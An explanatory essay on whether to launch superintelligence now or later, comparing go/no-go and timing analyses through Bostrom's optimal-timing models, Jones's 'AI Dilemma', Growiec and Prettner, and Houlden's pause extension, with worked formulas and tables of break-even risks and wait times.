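# Comparing the total benefits of AI with the benefits of getting AI sooner

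## The benefit of having AI and the benefit of having it sooner

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Several companies are trying to build it, and the people closest to the work expect both very good and very bad things from it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

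People often weigh the probability of extinction against everything superintelligence might bring, which is a reasonable way to choose between launching it now and never launching it. If it would give each living person centuries of good health, even a large chance of death can seem worth accepting, much as a dying person might accept a dangerous cure. But most people who want to slow AI down are asking whether to launch it now or later. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, everyone still alive gets its benefits ten years late. The comparison is then between the value of having those benefits ten years earlier and the risk that ten more years of safety work would have removed.

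In this debate, the launch is the moment developers deploy superintelligence, and the launch risk is the probability that launching at a given date kills everyone. A go/no-go comparison is between launching now and never launching, while a timing comparison is between launching now and launching later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that real deployment may well be gradual, but he models it as a single event to make the trade-off easier to see.

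People easily confuse the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having it sooner. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists objections she had heard to slowing AI, including, roughly, whether the plan was never to build powerful AI and to die when the sun swallows the Earth. That is a fair question for someone who proposes never building it, but few people do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". Amodei's September essay was about an extra year or two. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, described a plan for a stop of perhaps ten years, enforced through chips that can run AI models but not train them. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds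 It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Sometimes one person asks for both. US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, so it belongs in a timing comparison, while a ban, if she meant it literally, belongs in a go/no-go comparison.

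On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his statement. The same day, Anthropic's rival OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus, so the choice between getting AI sooner and getting it later is still largely up to the companies.

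### A patient who can wait

A hypothetical patient has an illness that kills 5% of sufferers each year. Without treatment, the patient would live about 20 more years on average. An operation would cure the illness and give the patient 60 more years, but today's version kills 20% of patients during surgery.

The standard way to decide whether the patient should have the operation at all is to compare expected values, multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An 80% chance of 60 years comes to 48 years, against 20 without the operation, so the patient should accept. The patient should accept any surgical risk below about 67%, the break-even risk at which the two choices are equally good. In this go/no-go comparison, a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, so if the operation gave 200 years instead of 60, the break-even risk would be 90%.

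Now suppose a safer method will be ready in a year, one that kills 10 patients in 100. If 100 patients wait for it, 5 die of the illness in the meantime, and about 85 of the other 95 survive the operation. Only 80 would survive if all 100 had the operation today, so waiting is better. If next year's method is only slightly safer and kills 18 in 100, about 78 of the original 100 survive, so the patient should not wait.

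| Choice | Alive after the operation, of 100 patients | Expected years if the operation gives 60 | Expected years if it gives 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never operate | – | about 20 | about 20 |
| Operate today (20% die) | 80 | 48.0 | 160.0 |
| Wait a year, then operate (10% die) | 85.5 | 52.3 | 172.0 |
| Wait a year, then operate (18% die) | 77.9 | 47.7 | 156.8 |

(The rows with a wait include the year, or nearly a year, that the patient lives through before the operation.)

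Every row except the first includes the years that the operation gives. If the operation gave more years, "never" would look worse, but the order of the other rows wouldn't change. The results of operating today and operating next year differ because 5 in 100 people die waiting and the surgical risk falls.

Suppose the surgical risk falls by a tenth in a year, whatever its starting level. Then the patient should have the operation today if today's risk is below about 23% with a prize of 60 years, or 31% with a prize of 200 years. This threshold never rises above about 34%, however large the prize. When the choice was between operating and never operating, the thresholds for the same two prizes were 67% and 90%, and the threshold approaches 100% as the prize grows. So showing that launching AI at a 60% risk is better than never launching it does not show that it is better than launching a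 year later.

Bostrom uses surgery in much the same way. Other writers had likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He rejects that comparison because someone who declines to play roulette walks away in good health, whereas humanity, in his view, is more like a patient with severe heart disease, for whom doing nothing is also dangerous. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation "and if so when", which depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to turn up. People who quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed tend to leave out this question of timing. Later in the paper, the patient puts off the operation in the hope of a safer method, while the disease continues to do damage. Bostrom's first model is a go/no-go comparison, and most of the rest of the paper is about timing.

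One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a surgeon asks the patient for consent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want to put those families in danger for a possible cure. This seems right, though nobody has asked the dying whether they would agree to a delay either. Another objection, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, is that Bostrom counts years of life and their quality, while an actual patient may also care that their children live happily or that the world does not end. Bostrom answered that he does discuss care for relatives, and that it is a reason both for and against delay, since people want their children to be safe and also want their parents to live to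 see the cure.

Humanity's situation differs from that of a patient awaiting surgery. A patient who dies waiting gets nothing from the operation, but if humanity waits a year for AI, a small share of people die and everyone else is still alive at the launch. How much that difference matters depends on whose lives count.

### Postponed for most, lost for some

For a healthy thirty-year-old, a year's delay means getting the benefits of superintelligence at thirty-one. If those benefits include a very long life, they lose little by waiting, because the long life need not be any shorter for starting later. Someone with six months to live would die before getting any of the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

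So "postponed" and "lost" are both correct descriptions of the same delay, for different people. Bostrom puts the number of deaths in the world at 170,000 a day, which comes to some 62 million a year, or a little under 1% of the people alive. The share of living people who die each year without advanced AI is the background mortality. It plays the part of the illness in the patient example. Those who die during the wait are the people for whom postponement is loss, and they are not a random sample: the old and the seriously ill have the most to lose from a delay. The young can wait. (Bostrom adds the poor and the miserable to those who should want an early launch, because they give up less if it goes wrong.)

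Grace writes that getting the benefits of AI a bit later is fine for posterity, but for the present generation it could mean dying on the cusp of something wonderful. She suspects that people are therefore tempted to aim for safe AI in time to save themselves.

The difference comes from two views about what makes an outcome good or bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this debate means the people now alive. A death during the wait then matters about as much as a death at launch, and the patient example applies to humanity fairly directly. On an impersonal view, the lives of everyone who might ever exist count, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. A failed launch then destroys far more than the lives of the people it kills, while a year's delay, despite the deaths during it, leaves almost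 all of the future intact.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately takes a person-affecting stance. He told critics on LessWrong that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. In a note at the head of the forum version, he also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and said he had planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside to keep the text from getting too long. The paper therefore does not give his overall verdict on when to launch superintelligence.

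Time discounting also matters. It means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, at a fixed rate a year. At 3% a year, a year of life ten years from now counts for about three quarters of a year of life today. Bostrom's models count the chance of dying before the benefit arrives separately. A more impatient person doesn't always want superintelligence sooner, because impatience also gives the distant centuries of extra life less weight relative to the risk of dying soon.

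### What the choice depends on

*How much risk does waiting remove?* In the patient example, the choice depended on whether next year's operation killed 10 patients in 100 or 18. The equivalent for AI is the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which launch risk falls in a year of waiting. A fall from 20% to 18% is a rate of 10% a year. The rate could be close to zero, in which case waiting would delay the benefits and barely reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That leaves open how fast the risk would fall. His September essay held that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the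 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

The most obvious harm of waiting another year for superintelligence is the deaths it might have prevented. Illness and poverty that it might have ended would also continue for that year, as would the risk of other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics, that it might have helped to prevent. But ordinary medicine could improve in the meantime, and then fewer people would die waiting.

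*Does the delay end?* So far, the patient who waits has always got the operation. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 10 chance that the hospital closes during the year and nobody ever operates. With the safer method and a prize of 60 years, waiting is still slightly better, at 49 expected years against 48. With a prize of 200 years, waiting is worse, at about 157 against 160. When a delay might become permanent, the full size of the prize matters again, and so does the go/no-go comparison, weighted by the chance that the delay never ends.

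Grace thinks delay is probably finite by default. She finds the fear that halted AI research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing some of the reasoning behind it. Bostrom lists a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban as one way a pause could go wrong.

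## Weighing the whole benefit against the risk

According to Bostrom, some people who want to halt AI indefinitely would want this even if the risk were far below the near-certain doom that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A 1 in 10 chance of AI killing everyone sounds like reason enough to stop.

Bostrom answers that stopping does not make anyone safe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive within several decades, and many old or ill people much sooner. He also expects the danger of other catastrophes to grow as technologies other than AI become more powerful. On this view, someone who turns down a 10% chance of dying at the launch will almost certainly die somewhat later anyway, and gives up everything that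 superintelligence might have brought. That seems a bad choice for anyone who wants to go on living.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom puts numbers on this argument. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 more years to live, roughly the life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would still die of accidents and other causes, but only after about 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

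If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom imagines that this could happen if ageing remained untreated for some reason. The limit rises if life gets better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, his formula would give 67% instead of 33% for the 20 extra years. For the 1,400-year life it would give 98.6% instead of 97%, a smaller increase because 97% is already close to 100%.

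Bostrom calls the model that gives the 97% very simple and uses it as a first step towards his models of timing. He does not offer the 97% as the risk he thinks humanity should accept.

In the simple model, a person who refuses superintelligence now never gets it later, so the 40 years are the life expectancy in a world where it never arrives. If it could arrive later, refusing now would be worth far more than 40 years. At a launch risk of 50%, launching now gives 700 expected years. If a year of safety work cut the risk to 45%, launching next year would give about 750, even after accounting for the 2.5% yearly chance of death that a 40-year life expectancy implies. Both numbers are far above 40, so comparing them with 40 doesn't help anyone choose between launching now and launching next year.

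### Getting rich at the risk of extinction

Economists have made the same kind of comparison using wealth as well as years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how long a society should go on using AI that makes it rich very quickly but might kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

In Jones's first model, an imaginary social planner who wants the best for everyone chooses how many years to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year it runs also carries a fixed chance of extinction, 1% in one version of the model and 2% in another. Jones says he made up these two risks to illustrate the trade-off.

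The planner weighs the gain from another year of AI, 10% more consumption, against a 1% chance of extinction. To compare the two, Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of death implies a value of about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so another year of AI is worth the risk. A 2% chance is equivalent to losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so the planner never turns the AI on.

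At the 1% risk, the planner eventually turns the AI off, because as people get richer, another 10% of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more. The planner stops when the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten, because at that point the loss from a 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth. Jones writes this condition as v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

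How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, people today have 6 units of wellbeing, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.

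With a yearly risk of 1%, these are the planner's best choices:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

So a planner with log utility accepts a 1 in 3 chance of ending humanity, and one with slightly different preferences accepts 1 in 25. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, neither runs the AI at all. Jones thinks both values are well within the range of what the risk might be, so these figures are hard to read as advice. He says he wants to show which assumptions matter.

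### After the planner turns it off

In Jones's model, once the planner turns the AI off, consumption stays forever at the level it has reached, without even ordinary economic growth. The planner can't turn the AI on again, and can't wait for a safer version, because the yearly risk never changes. Never using AI therefore means keeping today's standard of living permanently.

In Jones's model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the "years" measure how much of both the planner accepts, rather than elapsed time. Time discounting therefore cancels out of the calculation, and a planner who barely cares about the next century runs the AI for exactly as many "years" as one who cares about it as much as tomorrow. If the question were when to get AI, the discount rate would matter a great deal, because waiting delays the benefits.

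In the version with a 2% yearly risk, the planner refuses AI forever, but would run it within a few years if waiting reduced the risk enough. If the risk fell by a tenth for each year that people left the AI off and worked on making it safer, it would be about 1.6% after two years, and Jones's own rule would narrowly favour running the AI. After seven years the risk would be a little under 1%, and a planner with log utility would run the AI for more than 40 years.

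Jones acknowledges this in his conclusion, where he writes that it may be best to delay AI until people can't reduce the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply at that point.

### Longer lives

Jones also built a model in which the planner either adopts AI for good or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme version of what some economists call a singularity. AI might also halve the yearly death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100. All of the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption, and the planner accepts it up to these limits:

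| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, infinite wealth barely raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk, since people were already near the ceiling, but longer lives raise it a lot. According to Jones, this is because the risk of extinction and the chance to live longer are both measured in years of life, and an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. That is also why Bostrom's limit is so high. He counts only years of life, and he assumes they increase 35-fold, while Jones assumes they double.

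Putting more weight on the future can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner accepts. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, a more patient planner with a γ of 2 accepts a 3.1% risk instead of 7.1%, because extinction destroys a longer future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner accepts 91% instead of 30%, because lower death rates benefit every later generation and rejecting AI would give up all of those benefits. If the planner could delay AI instead, most of those generations would still have the longer lives.

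Jones mentions one reason all his limits may be too high. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is much worse.

### A limit of 0.28%

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) has the strictest limits. P(doom) is a nickname for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. The paper considers transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable job better than people. Growiec and Prettner think the economy would grow explosively only if such AI also took over the important decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise slow it down. Their planner compares a world in which AI takes over and consumption grows by, say, 30% a year with one in which AI never takes over and growth stays at its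 historical rate of 1.75%. In their model, everyone dies immediately if the AI turns out not to share human goals.

With a discount rate of 3% a year, their planner would accept a 45% chance of that under log utility. With a risk aversion of 1.5 (the same quantity as Jones's γ), which they consider more realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction.) If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would accept it if it came at least 42 years after the takeover under log utility, or at least 196 years after with a risk aversion of 1.5.

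A limit of 0.28% is surprisingly low compared with Jones's, and much of the difference arises because Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, the consumption below which a person dies. The numbers in their table are consistent only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much, which looks like yearly spending in dollars divided by a subsistence level of one dollar. With a risk aversion of 1.5, wellbeing again has a ceiling, and people at 47,000 times subsistence already have about 99.5% of the maximum. The planner therefore has almost nothing to gain from AI and rejects almost any risk. Few people would say their own lives are that close to the best possible. Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, which accounted for most of the increase in Jones's limits.

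Their main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, doesn't depend much on the exact limit. Their planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk even under log utility. But they derive the limit from a choice between AI taking over now and AI never taking over, which leaves out the option of building AI later, once that spending has made it safer.

### Adding a pause

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden (2024) changed Jones's model in two ways. He let the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off, and he let the planner pause before turning the AI on.

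Ordinary growth of 2% a year makes AI less attractive to the planner, because living standards then improve even without AI. With nearly log utility, 10% growth from AI and a yearly risk of 1%, ordinary growth cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. In another case, it leads the planner not to use AI at all. If AI brings growth of 30% a year, though, the extra 2% makes little difference.

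Houlden then tried a six-month pause, with AI growth at 30% a year and a yearly risk of 1% that the pause would reduce to 0.95% or 0.9%. In this model, a pause delays fast growth, and the planner discounts later benefits, but every year of running the AI becomes slightly safer. The pause was worth it only if people kept caring about extra consumption as they got richer, and even then only if the planner discounted the future slowly or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, and where it did harm, it lowered that value by around 0.4%.

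The answer depends on how much people care about getting richer, because that affects how long they would run the AI. A planner with log utility runs it for decades, so a small cut in the yearly risk adds up. Over 40 years, a yearly risk of 1% gives a total risk of 33%, and 0.9% gives 30%. A planner with a γ of 2 wants only a few years of AI, so making each year safer reduces the total risk very little.

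In the last part of the post, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, the first year of a pause cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.9%, while the tenth cuts it only from 0.41% to 0.37%. The loss from another year without fast growth doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point a longer pause is no longer worth it. In one of Houlden's cases that point came after 5 years, when the risk had fallen to 0.6%. In another it came after 13 years, when the risk had fallen to 0.27%. Planners who discounted the future less paused for longer. In many other cases, the best choice in Houlden's original table was not to pause.

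Some of those zeros were wrong because of an error in the code behind the table, which Houlden acknowledged in a note added to the post on 14 August 2025. The code stopped at a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different pause was better still. With the corrected code, the planner should pause in some of the cases where the original result was zero. Houlden left the old table and the text around it in place, so the post still makes pauses look harder to justify than his model implies.

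This kind of mistake can happen when a short pause does no good but a long one does. With the 2% yearly risk in Jones's model, the AI is still too dangerous to use after a month, so waiting a month looks no better than not waiting. But waiting seven years makes 40 years of growth worthwhile.

Houlden warns against taking these results too literally. A pause doesn't make AI safer unless people spend it on safety work, and he assumes they do. He also leaves out the possibility that people would learn during a pause how dangerous AI is, which would be a reason to wait even if the danger stayed the same.

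### When refusing now means refusing for good

The whole benefit is the right thing to weigh against the risk when the alternative to launching superintelligence now is never launching it. Someone who proposes a permanent ban has to explain why it is worth giving up everything that superintelligence could bring, even if most of it would only come later.

The same is true if safety work has stopped helping. Suppose the launch risk will stay at 15% whatever anyone does. Launching in ten years would carry the same risk as launching now, and more people would have died in the meantime. Leaving aside what else might improve during those years, there's no reason to prefer a later date, so the only question is whether to launch at all. Jones describes this situation at the end of his paper.

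A person with six months to live would not live to benefit from delayed AI. If Bostrom's calculation assumed half a year of remaining life instead of 40 years, the limit on acceptable risk would be 99.96%. Governments have to decide for both the dying and the healthy, and to allow for the chance that a pause becomes permanent.

Even if delay is possible, a go/no-go comparison can sometimes rule out launching now. If launching now is worse than never launching, it can't be the best option, however fast safety is improving. For Jones's planner with a γ of 2, who expects 10% growth and no increase in lifespan, launching is worse than never launching at any risk above 4.9%. At a risk of 3%, launching is better than never launching, but the planner still has to find out whether the risk would fall to 2% next year.

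## Timing for the sake of people alive today

The 97% limit came from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In most of the rest of his paper, Bostrom keeps the same values but lets people who don't launch now launch later. He still counts only people alive today.

Bostrom converts the 40 years that people have left without superintelligence, and the 1,400 they have after a successful launch, into death rates of m0 = 1/40 a year (2.5%) and m1 = 1/1,400 a year (0.07%). The 2.5% is well above the share of people who actually die each year, which makes waiting look worse. He also adds a rate of safety progress, g, and treats launch risk as falling continuously at a rate r = −ln(1 − g), so if g is 10% a year, r is 0.105.

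### Whether to wait another year

Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who waits another year will face a risk about 5 percentage points lower. A successful launch is worth 1,400 years, so the lower risk is worth about 74 expected years, and the person also gets to live the extra year. But they have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing the 700 expected years it offers at a risk of 50%. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, so waiting is much better.

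At a launch risk of 10%, another year of safety work lowers that risk by only about 1 percentage point, which adds about 15 years of expected life. The chance of dying during the wait takes away 31.5 years, because the launch would probably have succeeded, so launching is better than waiting.

In general, waiting a little longer is better as long as r·p·1,400 + 1 is greater than m0·(1 − p)·1,400, where p is the current launch risk. Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives:

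r·p + m1 > m0·(1 − p)

The two sides are equal at the break-even risk:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

People should wait while the launch risk is above p* and launch once it has fallen that far. Bostrom reaches the same rule in an appendix by writing the expected years of life as a function of the launch date t and finding the maximum:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400.

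If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the break-even risk is 1 − m1/m0, which is the go/no-go limit of 97% again.

### Why the size of the benefit hardly matters

Bostrom doesn't list break-even risks for his timing models, but they follow from his formulas by arithmetic:

| Rate of safety progress | 1,400 years after launch | 14,000 years after launch | 1,400 years, 3% time discounting | 1,400 years, 3% time discounting, life twice as good |
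|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 99.7% | 44.2% | 72.1% |
| 1% a year | 69.3% | 71.1% | 37.3% | 60.9% |
| 10% a year | 18.6% | 19.1% | 15.1% | 24.7% |
| 50% a year | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

With progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 18.6%, even though the values are the same. Making life after the launch ten times longer raises the acceptable risk only to 19.1%, and an infinitely long life would raise it to 19.2%.

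The size of the benefit barely affects the choice of when to launch, because a person loses the same long life whether they die while waiting or in a failed launch. Making that life ten times longer makes both losses ten times as large, so the choice depends on which death is more likely. The only thing that doesn't grow with the benefit is the extra year of ordinary life gained by waiting, which is already almost nothing next to 1,400 years.

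The formula also equals the go/no-go limit multiplied by m0/(m0 + r). The go/no-go limit depends on the size of the benefit and can't exceed 100%, while the multiplier depends only on how fast people die and how fast safety improves. If safety improves by 10% a year, the multiplier is about 0.19. Anyone who expects that rate of improvement but uses the 97% limit to argue for launching now is therefore overstating the acceptable risk about fivefold.

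The size of the benefit does matter when it is small. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk at 10% a year would be 6.4%. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post doubted that everyone would get the longer life, since the rich might keep it for themselves. If a random tenth of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the break-even risk would still be about 15%, but it would fall to about 5% if only 1 in 100 got the longer life.

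The benefit would also be small if living much past seventy added little to a life, a view Bostrom compares to a cup that is already full. He agrees that people who hold this view should want much later launches, but he thinks they confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about the value of a person's nine-hundredth year.

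### Impatience and better lives

Time discounting changes the go/no-go limit much more than the timing limit. At 3% a year, 40 remaining years count for about 18, and 1,400 years count for about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, so the go/no-go limit falls from 97% to 44%. But at 10% progress, the timing limit (the break-even risk for waiting) falls only from 18.6% to about 15%.

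The discount rate, ρ, enters the formula as an addition to the denominator:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

Without safety progress, adding 0.03 to a denominator of 0.025 more than doubles it. With 10% progress, the denominator is already 0.13, so adding 0.03 makes much less difference.

With 3% discounting and 10% progress, a life twice as good after the launch raises the limit from 15% to about 25%. Even an infinitely good life would raise it only to 34%, because the limit cannot exceed (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). Bostrom himself notes that once life after the launch is good enough, what matters is the chance of living to see it.

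Without discounting, the same ceiling is 19%, so a person who expects a vastly better life and discounts the future should accept a higher risk than one who doesn't discount. Discounting reduces the value of the benefit by 3% for each year of delay, on top of the 2.5% chance of dying. When the benefit is large enough, this extra loss from delay matters more than the lower weight that discounting gives to distant centuries.

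### How long to wait

If the launch risk is above the break-even risk, the best wait is the time it takes to fall that far. At 10% progress, a risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to 18.6%. These are some of the waits in Bostrom's tables, with one correction:

| What counts | Safety progress a year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
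| | 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| | 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 1% | none | none | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 92.9 years |
| | 10% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| | 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| With 3% discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 1% | none | 4.2 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
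| | 10% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| | 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

The first row contains a correction. For a 95% risk with 1% progress, Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, which is probably a copying mistake because the next cell has the same value. A commenter who recalculated the table got about 31.4 years, which matches the result from the formula.

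The longest waits come when safety progress is slow but not negligible. When only years of life count and the launch risk starts at 80%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 14.3 years if it falls by 1%, 13.8 if it falls by 10% and 4.6 if it falls by 50%. Very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, and very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough.

Some of the waits are so long that they amount to never launching. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only about 15% of today's people would still be alive after 76 years. In another cell, with 3% discounting, progress of 0.1% a year and a risk of 80%, the best wait is 612 years, longer than anyone now alive would live.

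Even during one of the shorter waits, 9.4 years in the case with a 50% risk and 10% progress, about a fifth of the people alive today would die at Bostrom's mortality rate. Waiting still raises the average person's life expectancy from about 700 years to about 910.

When the risk is close to break-even, the exact date matters little. At a risk of 20% with 10% progress, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years would reduce life expectancy to about 1,094 years, and waiting ten would reduce it to about 1,023.

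Launching too early can be a bigger mistake than launching too late. Suppose people don't know whether the risk is 20% or 50%. If they wait 9.4 years and the risk turns out to have been 20%, they lose about 87 expected years compared with the best date. If they launch after eight months and the risk was 50%, they lose about 173. (These are calculations from Bostrom's formula, again at 10% progress.)

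Under the model, the time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and that level stays the same from year to year. One commenter on the forum worried that the launch would never come, because a model that gives a wait of three years now might give three years again if people reran it next year for whoever is alive then. It would give two years, because the risk would be lower by then.

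### People who dislike gambles

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. He values a life of x years in proportion to x^(1 − γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. Jones used higher values of γ, from 1 to 3, but applied them to consumption rather than length of life.

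With this change, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years at a 20% risk and 10% progress, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years at a 50% risk. Both comparisons assume 3% discounting and life twice as good after the launch.

Some of this extra waiting has nothing to do with safety. With a 50% risk and progress of only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 1.9 years, during which the risk falls from 50% to 49.9%. People wait because the formula treats their lives as starting now, which makes their next few years worth the most, and they want to be sure of some of those years before taking the risk. The 4.2-day wait in the table has the same cause. A formula that also counted the years people have already lived would probably give less of this waiting.

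Bostrom reports that in this model, if the launch risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21%. If it falls by half each year, the best time is when it reaches about 4%. Even this fairly cautious model can therefore recommend a launch with a 1 in 5 chance of killing everyone, because the yearly chance of dying while waiting comes to outweigh the reduction in risk from waiting another year.

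### A pause after AGI exists

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence at any time, and safety improved at a steady rate. In reality nobody can launch it yet, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods, separated by the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of the thinking that people do. Bostrom doesn't define it precisely, and uses it here for a system that developers could deploy but haven't yet.

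He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how the real one will behave. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. The easiest problems would soon run out, though. He turns this into numbers as follows:

- For the first 0.3 years (3.6 months) after AGI arrives, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
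- For the next year, it falls by 25% a year.
- For five years after that, it falls by 5% or 10% a year, the same rate as before AGI.
- From then on, it falls by 2% a year.

Under these assumptions, the risk falls by about 30% in the first 3.6 months and by nearly half in 1.3 years. These are the best pauses, counted from the arrival of AGI, in five of Bostrom's eight scenarios. The ordinary rate applies before AGI and in the five slower years. The risks at the top are those of a launch today.

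| AGI arrives | Ordinary rate of progress | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
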